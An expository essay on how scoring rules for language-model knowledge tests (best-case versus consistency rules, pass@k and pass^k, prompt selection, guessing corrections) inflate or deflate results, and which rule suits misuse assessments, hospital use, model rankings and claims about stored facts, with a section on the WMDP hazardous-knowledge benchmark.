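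Suppose a model knows no debut venues, but for each band it picks one of four plausible venues and always gives that answer. It will be right for about a quarter of the bands, and for those it will be right every time, whether it is asked eight times or a thousand. If it also gives the same answer in every wording, it will pass every route for those bands. The best-case and consistency rules would then both credit it with knowing about 25 per cent of the facts.

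Calderon and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by shuffling their multiple-choice options so that the right answer appeared in each position exactly twice in eight attempts. A model that always picked the first option would get two out of eight and fail. Shuffling doesn't help if the model favours a particular name.

An evaluator can check for that by asking about other Manchester bands that made their debuts elsewhere. Suppose a model that knows the answer for Oasis always gives it. Its right answer then multiplies the odds that it knows the fact by only about 3 if it also names the Boardwalk for 30 per cent of the other bands, but by 100 if it does so for 1 per cent of them.

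### Repeated attempts and pass^$k$

Pass@$k$, the best-case measure for repeated attempts, has a counterpart for the consistency rule. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^$k$ ("pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, for work such as customer service that requires consistency. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of attempts has about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

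The two measures can distinguish models with the same average score. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compare an imaginary model that solves each problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50 per cent. Over ten attempts, the first model has a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent and a pass^10 of 0.1 per cent, while the second scores 50 per cent on both.

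Pass@$k$ rewards guessing when $k$ is large. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts at each, the model eventually got every problem right. They propose reporting Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a proportion $\tau$ of its attempts, which is almost the same as the threshold rule for a single route. They also prove that pass@$k$ is a weighted average of Cover@$\tau$ over all thresholds:

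$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau.$$

As $k$ grows, the weight moves towards thresholds near zero. For pass@100, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7 per cent, so the score depends heavily on problems that a model almost never solves.

The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Dragoi and colleagues trained versions of the same model with different methods and tested them on integration problems. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the version trained with GRPO scored 66.0 per cent and the version trained with KL-Cov scored 62.0 per cent. At 80 per cent, the KL-Cov version led by 56.3 to 48.7 per cent.

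Estimating these measures from a few answers introduces another bias. Model A answered the direct question about Oasis correctly six times out of eight. Putting 0.75 into the formula for pass^3 gives 42 per cent, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method overestimates consistency on average. Cubing a success rate magnifies errors that are too high more than errors that are too low. With $c$ right answers out of $N$, an unbiased estimate is

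$$\widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers in which every answer is right. For Model A it is $20/56$, or 36 per cent.

None of these formulas carries over directly to different routes. A later paper on code generation, also titled *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), points out that pass@$k$ assumes independent answers to the same prompt. Routes have different success rates, so even if they were independent, an evaluator would have to multiply the individual rates. Model A averaged 77 per cent across its six routes, and $0.77^6$ is about 21 per cent. But if it answers once on each route, its chance of getting all six right is only 7 per cent, because it nearly always fails the reverse question. Averaging the rates first overstates consistency whenever they differ, and it understates the chance that at least one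 route succeeds.

### Choosing the best prompt

Evaluators often try many prompts on the same set of questions and report the best prompt's score. Luck inflates this score less than it would if they chose the best prompt separately for each fact, but the score is still too high. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that evaluators should compare the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the chance that one guesser gets at most $k$ questions right, the chance that the best of $t$ independent guessers does so is $F(k)^t$.

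On 100 questions with two options each, a single guesser averages 50 per cent, while the best of ten averages 57.5 per cent. This gap shrinks as questions are added, and with 1,000 questions it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5 per cent. If an evaluator instead counted a question as correct whenever any of the ten guessers got it right, the average score would be 99.9 per cent.

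Yauney and Mimno tested six small models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, usually with 200 prompts that contained different worked examples. The best prompt beat the expected accuracy of random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Some of the models in those 56 may still have had a little ability, because answers to similar prompts tend to agree, so 200 prompts provide fewer than 200 independent chances of a lucky score. Comparing the best prompt with the best guesser, rather than with expected accuracy, also better predicted whether that prompt would beat chance on new questions.

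### "Some" and "all" in one study

The number of routes can mislead in a different way when a study applies "some" to one kind of task and "all" to another. Calderon and colleagues require one success in two tasks with the source text for encoding, and four in four without it for knowledge. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six tasks. Then

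$$\text{encoded} = 1-0.1^2 = 99\%, \qquad \text{known} = 0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

A third of the facts would seem to be stored but hard to recall, even though the source text made no difference to the model. If Calderon and colleagues had required success on both encoding tasks and on only one of the four questions, their rule would have credited the same model with encoding 81 per cent of the facts and knowing almost all of them.

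Their actual figures for GPT-5 without thinking are 95.3 per cent encoded and 61.8 per cent known. The resemblance to the illustration does not show that the scoring causes GPT-5's gap, because the illustration's 90 per cent is invented and real tasks are not independent. If a model failed all six tasks on the same tenth of the facts, both figures would be 90 per cent.

Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9 per cent and both reverse questions on 74 per cent. The published shares imply that it passed all four questions on roughly 65 per cent. That is closer to the figure of about 61 per cent expected if success in the two directions were independent than to the 74 per cent expected if it had passed the direct questions on every fact where it passed the reverse ones. GPT-5 therefore loses credit for many facts when both directions are required. But it failed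 at least one direct question on 17 per cent of its encoded facts, so that requirement can't account for the whole gap.

Calderon and colleagues also repeated their analysis with thresholds up to 0.99, which in practice requires every graded answer on a route to be right. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so a few lucky samples cannot explain their high encoding scores. Recall failures made up a larger share of errors at stricter thresholds, but mixing the rules could also produce that result. A model that got 95 per cent of answers right on all six tasks would encode and know nearly every fact at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.99 it would encode 89 per cent and know only 19 per cent. The threshold checks are therefore stronger evidence that models encode most facts than they are for the size of the recall gap.

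Comparisons within one type of task are safer. Direct and reverse questions each came in two phrasings, and a model had to pass both, so the number of routes cannot explain why GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reverse questions. The phrasing tests also avoid this problem because they compared one question with another. The comparison between multiple-choice and open questions used equal numbers of each, but models were more likely to pass the multiple-choice questions by luck.

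The finding that rare facts are harder to recall than to encode is more vulnerable to these biases, because it compares results under the two different rules. If a model passed each task on 95 per cent of popular facts and 85 per cent of rare ones, again independently, its gap would be 2 points for encoding and 29 for recall, even though rare facts were no harder on the recall tasks than on the encoding tasks. Rare facts may still be harder to recall than to encode, but Gemini-3-Pro's gaps of 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall probably overstate the difference.

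A fairer comparison would apply both rules to the same number of questions. Calderon and colleagues could report how many facts a model passed on at least one question and how many it passed on both, for each pair of questions: the two tasks with source text and the two direct questions without it. They have already collected the necessary answers.

### Reducing the bias

Evaluators can prevent some of these errors by fixing the routes, the number of answers and the threshold before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep adding routes until a model succeeds. With eight answers per route, a random guesser still has an even chance of passing at least one of 25 routes. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities need freedom to try new methods, but they can do this on practice tasks, as METR recommends, and fix the routes before the final test.

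Choosing a prompt on one set of facts and reporting its score on another also helps. To test whether a model knows one particular fact, an evaluator can instead find a successful route and then collect eight fresh answers on it. In the example with ten routes, this would lower the guesser's chance of credit from 24 to 0.7 per cent and hardly affect the reliable model. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studied maths problems that a model rarely solves, using one set of answers to identify the problems and another to measure how often the model solved them. Using the same answers for both would have made success on the selected problems partly automatic. Fresh answers don't expose a lucky guess that the model always repeats, though, so an evaluator still needs to ask about similar facts.

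Evaluators can also subtract the credit that guessing would earn. If $\gamma$ is the chance that a model gets credit for a fact it doesn't know, and a model that knows a fact always gets credit, then a score of $a$ corresponds to an estimated share of known facts of

$$K = \frac{a-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ten four-option questions with one answer each, $\gamma$ is 0.944, and a best-case score of 97 per cent implies that the model knows only 47 per cent of the facts. With eight answers per route, $\gamma$ falls to 0.242, and the same model would score about 60 per cent. The correction depends heavily on the guessing rate. If the model's guesses were right 30 per cent of the time instead of 25, a score of 60 per cent would imply that it knew 27 per cent of the facts, and a score of 97 per cent would give a negative estimate.

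Every score should come with an interval, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many studies of agents give only pass@1, often from a single run. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when all the answers agree. If a model gets eight out of eight answers wrong, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Zhou calculates that if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right, all eight will be wrong 43 per cent of the time.

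Collecting more answers to the same questions does not make up for testing few facts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error of the average was 7.3 points, but it appeared to be 2.5 when they treated the 400 attempts as separate tasks. An evaluator who wants to generalise from a knowledge test to other facts should therefore calculate the confidence interval from the number of facts, not the number of answers.

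Calderon and colleagues repeatedly resampled the models' answers to check that eight per question were enough. The share of facts that a model passed on a given task varied by less than one percentage point across the middle 90 per cent of resamples. That range reflects only the randomness in a model's answers about those 2,150 facts. If the facts were a random sample from Wikipedia, the 95 per cent interval around GPT-5's 61.8 per cent would extend about two points either side. Neither interval accounts for the choice of routes, so an evaluator would also need to recalculate the score with different sets of routes and report how much it changes.

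## Which rule fits which decision, and should consistency be reported separately?

An evaluator who has fixed the routes, the number of answers and the threshold still has to choose a rule, and the choice can nearly double the score. In the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, 49.2 per cent in at least one wording and 25.0 per cent in every wording.

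One position is that evaluators should apply a single standard of knowledge to every model and purpose, and the opposing position is that the standard should depend on the decision the evaluation will inform.

### One standard or several

A single standard would stop developers from choosing whichever rule gives the result they want. For example, a developer could use the best-case rule to advertise its model's knowledge of medicine and the consistency rule to play down its knowledge of toxins. It might report 90 per cent for medicine and 40 per cent for toxins. Both figures would be accurate, but a reader who compared them would conclude that the model knows far more about medicine, when it may know both subjects equally well.

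This is a good reason to take the choice of rule away from developers, but an outside body could still fix one rule for safety tests and another for medical products before anyone sees the results. A single rule would serve some decisions badly. Under the consistency rule, a safety team would overlook about half of the SimpleQA facts that GPT-4.1 can produce. A hospital that used the best-case rule would credit the model with facts that a pharmacist might get only after rewording her question several times.

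Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) defend the other position in *State of What Art?*, arguing that evaluators should choose a metric to suit the purpose of the evaluation instead of looking for one that suits everybody. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many versions of each instruction. Mistakes also do more harm in some settings than in others, which seems to support their view.

A critic could reply that the stakes should change how much evidence people demand, but not what they are trying to establish. Courts require stronger proof to imprison someone than to award damages, even when the question in both cases is whether the defendant committed the same act. Similarly, a safety team and a hospital might set different thresholds for evidence while meaning the same thing by "knows".

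The reply fails because the two decisions depend on different events, as well as differing in how serious a mistake would be. The safety team needs to find out whether someone who tries many methods can get a fact out of the model, while the hospital needs to find out whether a pharmacist who asks once, in her own words, will get the right answer. Both teams can be right about a model that names the Boardwalk after a source passage and the Haçienda in reply to a direct question. Some of the dispute is therefore about the word "know". A supporter of a single standard could reserve that word for facts that pass the consistency rule and still want the safety team to report everything it elicited.

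### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists have long used two standards to test people. Lee Cronbach, whose textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* was first published in 1949, distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. An intelligence test, for example, measures how well people can do at their best, while a personality questionnaire measures what they usually do.

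In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) applied the distinction to supermarket cashiers. They tested how quickly and accurately the cashiers could ring up groceries when trying their hardest, and compared the results with electronic records of their normal work. The two measures correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary day. An employer who needs staff for a sudden rush might use the test, while one who wants short queues all year should use the records, and neither has to decide which figure is a cashier's real speed.

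The comparison with language models supports matching the rule to the decision, but it is imperfect. For people, the gap between typical and maximum performance comes largely from effort. Sackett and colleagues say that measuring maximum performance requires people to know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep it up. A model's best score depends much more on what the evaluator does, and a better prompt next year could raise it.

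The consistency rule is also stricter than a measure of typical performance. A cashier's typical performance is her average over ordinary days, whereas the consistency rule is more like judging her by her slowest shift. For a model, the nearest equivalent to typical performance is its average score over the wordings that people really use.

### Four decisions

The table shows how the routes, the rule and the most expensive mistake change with the decision.

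| Decision | Admissible routes | Rule | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding misuse | Anything the expected misuser could try, including web search and, if she has access, fine-tuning | Best-case | Missing a fact she could get |
| Relying on a model's answers | The wordings, languages and settings of real users | Average weighted by use, plus the consistency rule where any error is serious | Crediting a fact that some users will get wrong |
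| Comparing models | The same routes and the same budget for every model | Whichever rule fits the purpose of the comparison | Ranking models wrongly because of unequal testing |
| Claiming that a fact is stored | Routes that neither supply the answer nor make it easy to infer | Best-case, with controls | Crediting the model with supplied knowledge |

For decisions about misuse, the elicitation routes that count depend on the misuser's access to the model. If a developer first offers a model online and later publishes its parameters, the evaluator should test it again with more routes, even though the model has not changed.

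When a hospital relies on a model's answers, the only ways of eliciting an answer that should count are the ones its staff will use. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models needed thinking to recall 10 to 20 per cent of facts, so a hospital that turns thinking off to save money should test the model with thinking off. Answers that depend on a source passage or a list of options would not count, because a pharmacist using the model won't supply either.

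The consistency rule is not always the best choice here. If $p_r$ is the share of users who ask in wording $r$, the chance that a user gets a correct answer about a fact is

$$\sum_r p_r\, g(r).$$

If a model always answers a question correctly in nine wordings and always fails in a tenth, it gets no credit under the consistency rule, however rare the tenth wording is. If one user in a thousand uses the tenth wording, 99.9 per cent of users get the right answer, but if 40 per cent use it, only 60 per cent do. An average weighted by how often users choose each wording distinguishes these cases.

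An average can still hide which users get the wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, culture and command of the language, so errors could fall mostly on one group. One wrong answer about a drug's maximum safe dose could also be fatal. A hospital could reasonably let the model answer only about doses for which it passes the consistency rule, and send staff to a reference work for the rest.

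The best-case rule has a place in products too. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the highest score across instructions for developers who put a fixed instruction around whatever the user types. The developer can choose the best instruction, provided she checks it on new examples, but she can't choose the pharmacist's wording. If $i$ is the instruction and $r$ the user's wording, she should look for

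$$\max_i \sum_r p_r\, g(i,r).$$

This takes the best case for what the developer controls and the average for what she doesn't.

The best-case rule also applies to claims about what a model has stored, but the permitted ways of eliciting an answer differ from those for claims about misuse. A misuse test should include a search engine if a misuser could connect one to the model. Tests of storage should exclude search, because an answer found on the web is no evidence that the model's parameters contained the fact.

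Which error is worst can also depend on the decision. For a researcher who studies memory, it is usually crediting a model with a fact that the prompt supplied. If a developer claims to have removed a private person's address from a model, missing an address that is still there would be worse. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that every admissible elicitation method fails to recover the address.

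### Comparing models

One format may be enough for evaluators who only want to rank models. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking, and concluded that benchmarks are reasonable for comparing models even though they overstate each model's performance.

Mizrahi and colleagues found much less stable rankings. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of equivalent instructions produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning the two rankings disagreed on the order of more pairs of models than they agreed on. On one task, a model ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

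The two results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Lunardi and colleagues reworded questions but kept the instruction and the answer options fixed. Their models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, so many were too far apart to change places in the ranking. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for tasks such as finding a rhyme, and some of their small models could follow these instructions only in certain wordings. They also picked, from around 200 instructions per task, the pair whose rankings of the models differed most. A fixed format is therefore safer for ranking models of very different ability than for ranking models of similar ability.

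Even a perfectly stable ranking could be wrong for a particular decision. The table gives two models' TruthfulQA scores, in per cent, from the study by Faghih and colleagues.

| Questions answered correctly | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3 14B with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| In the original wording | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| In at least one wording | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| In every wording | 58.5 | 64.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 are level on the usual measure, but GPT-4.1 leads under the best-case rule and Qwen-3 under the consistency rule. A safety team using the first rule and a hospital using the second could therefore rank them in opposite orders. The evidence for this reversal is inconclusive. The scores come from 405 questions for GPT-4.1 and 293 for Qwen-3, and the questions may differ in difficulty. If each set were a random sample, GPT-4.1's lead would be about 2.3 standard errors and Qwen-3's about 1.7, and Qwen-3's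 would fall just short of the usual level for statistical significance.

A model's score can also vary widely with its scaffold, the software around it. Suppose an independent tester runs one model twice on the same interactive tasks. The model scores 60 per cent with the standard scaffold that the tester uses for every developer's models, and 95 per cent with a scaffold that its own developer designed.

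This invented case is about solving tasks, so neither score measures the factual knowledge a model has stored, but choosing between the scores resembles choosing between the rules. The 60 per cent figure is right for comparing models, because giving one model special software would be unfair to the others. A safety team should give more weight to the 95 per cent figure if someone misusing the model could get the same software. A customer should use whichever figure matches the software she will run.

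### A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a hard case because evaluators use a single-format test for a decision that calls for the best-case rule. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid helping attackers, the experts who wrote them asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge instead of the most dangerous facts.

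Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But they say a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon.

Low scores on multiple-choice questions are worth taking seriously, because a model that cannot recognise the right answer among the options will usually have trouble producing it. But the format can also hide knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common scoring method for the 408 chemistry questions, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer labels and takes the highest. This prevents the model from refusing, but also from reasoning before it answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7 per cent of the same questions, about seven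 in all. Answering all seven correctly would have raised its score of 73.3 per cent by less than two points.

High scores are weaker evidence of knowledge than they look, because models can guess many of the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a stricter biology test of 868 questions, made by removing every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. If the original test had the usual 1,273 questions, nearly a third were guessable in this way, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on only one in 64.

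A model that guessed those 405 answers correctly and chose at random on the other 868 would score about 49 per cent, almost twice the 25 per cent expected from chance. But some of those guesses may reflect real knowledge. A model that understands biology could notice that only one option describes something that exists, so the stricter test probably discards some questions that do measure knowledge.

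Comparisons between models avoid some of these problems. Code World Model scored 78.1 per cent on biology and 64.6 per cent on chemistry, and the report concludes that it is on par with or below similar open models. In chemistry, it was 1.3 points behind Qwen3-Coder, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points on each score. Both models answered questions in the same format, so guessable options may have raised their scores by a similar amount. The comparison suggests that releasing Code World Model would add little hazardous knowledge to what people can already download, though it does not show that any of the models is safe. This inference assumes that better elicitation would not help Code World Model more than the others.

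WMDP is best used in a misuse assessment as a quick first test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows lighter automated tests at chosen points in a model's development, in addition to the full assessment before release. An evaluator could run the questions with and without answer options, with reasoning, after worked examples and after fine-tuning on related material, then take the best result. If that result crossed a cautious threshold, the evaluator would then test what the model can help people do. The biology assessment in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used knowledge tests alongside tests of agents, refusals and the help people get from the model.

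WMDP can also test "unlearning", which is training that removes knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving general knowledge. A low score on one format is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone, but they also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover it. If outsiders can download the model, the developer should also check whether fine-tuning on related facts brings the knowledge back.

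### Maximum, average and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to report a model's results over many instructions. MaxP is its score with the best instruction, and AvgP is its average score over all of them. The combined performance score lowers the maximum when the average is far below it:

$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP}\times\bigl(1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})\bigr).$$

They suggest CPS for choosing a model for a general chatbot, which should be both capable and robust. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses all three scores and also reports each prompt's highest and lowest score across models to show which prompts work well in general.

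CPS can hide the difference it is meant to capture. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a MaxP of 0.74 and an AvgP of only 0.17, which gives

$$0.74\times(1-0.57)\approx 0.32.$$

A model that scored 0.32 with every instruction would have the same CPS as Falcon. A developer who can find Falcon's best instruction should prefer Falcon, while one whose users write their own instructions should prefer the steadier model.

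Quantiles of a model's scores across prompts give more detail. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the score for each of many prompt templates and reports quantiles of the results. It suggests the 95 per cent quantile as the score an expert at prompting could reach, the median as typical performance, and the 5 per cent quantile as the low end for someone unfamiliar with prompting.

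To save money, their method, PromptEval, tests each question with only a few of the templates and estimates the remaining results. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer to question $j$ with template $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. For 100 templates on MMLU, PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately from as many answers as two ordinary single-template tests would need.

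All these schemes calculate a score for each wording or template and then summarise those scores, which discards the information about whether a model gets the *same* facts right each time. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models are tested on 100 facts in four wordings. Model C gets the same 60 facts right in every wording. Model D gets 30 facts right in all four wordings, 60 in exactly two, and 10 in none. The facts it gets right in two wordings are spread evenly across the four, so Model D also gets 60 facts right in each wording.

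| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each wording | 60 | 60 |
| Maximum, average and combined score | 60 | 60 |
| Every quantile | 60 | 60 |
| Right in at least one wording | 60 | 90 |
| Right in every wording | 60 | 30 |
| Midpoint of the two rows above | 60 | 60 |

Models C and D get the same result on every measure based on whole-test scores. Yet a misuser could get 90 facts out of Model D and only 60 out of Model C, while a hospital that accepts only facts a model gets right in every wording could rely on twice as many from Model C. Averaging the best-case and consistency scores into one composite also hides this difference.

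A per-fact profile keeps this information because it classifies each fact before counting. Calderon and colleagues use five such profiles, which also separate facts that a model has not encoded from facts it cannot recall. Faghih and colleagues' comparison of wordings cannot make this distinction.

### A separate figure for consistency

The invented models show why accuracy alone is not enough, but models that nearly always decline to answer would also score well on a separate measure of agreement. In the SimpleQA tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate of the 13 models without thinking, at 1.8 per cent, but got less than 1 per cent of the questions right.

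Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly in every wording. Their results also divide into three groups that add up to 100 per cent, as in this table for SimpleQA.

| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 50.8 |
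| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 23.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4 | 14.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.3 | 2.2 | 97.5 |

The "always right" column is the consistency score, and adding the "sometimes right" column to it gives the best-case score. Repeating a wrong answer or always declining doesn't raise either score. The table also shows that GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.1-mini in the original wording, 19.8 to 15.7 per cent, comes from facts that GPT-4o gets right only sometimes. The average should be reported too, because "sometimes" could mean one wording in nine or eight in nine.

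Cost is a fair objection to testing every fact in several ways, but the cost is often manageable. Calderon and colleagues say that fully profiling a leading model on WikiProfile costs about $500. That pays for 344,000 answers, with the model answering ten questions per fact, each eight times with thinking and eight times without. Leaving out the multiple-choice questions would remove 40 per cent of the answers. By comparison, Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing WMDP. The objection is stronger for small research groups that test many models, and for tasks that take an agent hours.

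PromptEval can measure only some kinds of consistency with less testing. When it uses only as many prompts as two ordinary tests, each question appears with about two of the 100 templates. That is enough to estimate how often a model's results agree across a whole benchmark, but not to identify which facts it gets right with every template.

Developers could also game a consistency figure by choosing nearly identical wordings or by training a model on the test's wordings. An independent evaluator could prevent this by writing new wordings for each test. Mizrahi and colleagues found that skipping manual checks of automatic paraphrases had little effect on how models ranked by maximum, average or combined score. Rankings before and after the checks correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, except on one task with a scoring error.

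That shortcut would not work for the consistency rule, because between 10 and 16 per cent of those paraphrases were faulty and a model can lose its credit over a single faulty wording. New wordings therefore need checking, which adds work.

An evaluator who reports several figures can lead with the score that fits the decision and name its condition in the same sentence, such as "25 per cent correct in every wording tested". Readers want one number, and a developer with two can advertise the better one. But a single figure can be just as unclear or selective if nobody states how the evaluator obtained it.

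A separate consistency figure is worth the extra work for knowledge benchmarks and for products that people will rely on, as long as it counts only correct answers. It is less useful in a misuse test. If a misuser can recognise the right answer, inconsistency only means that she needs more attempts, and the success rate on the best route shows more directly how many.
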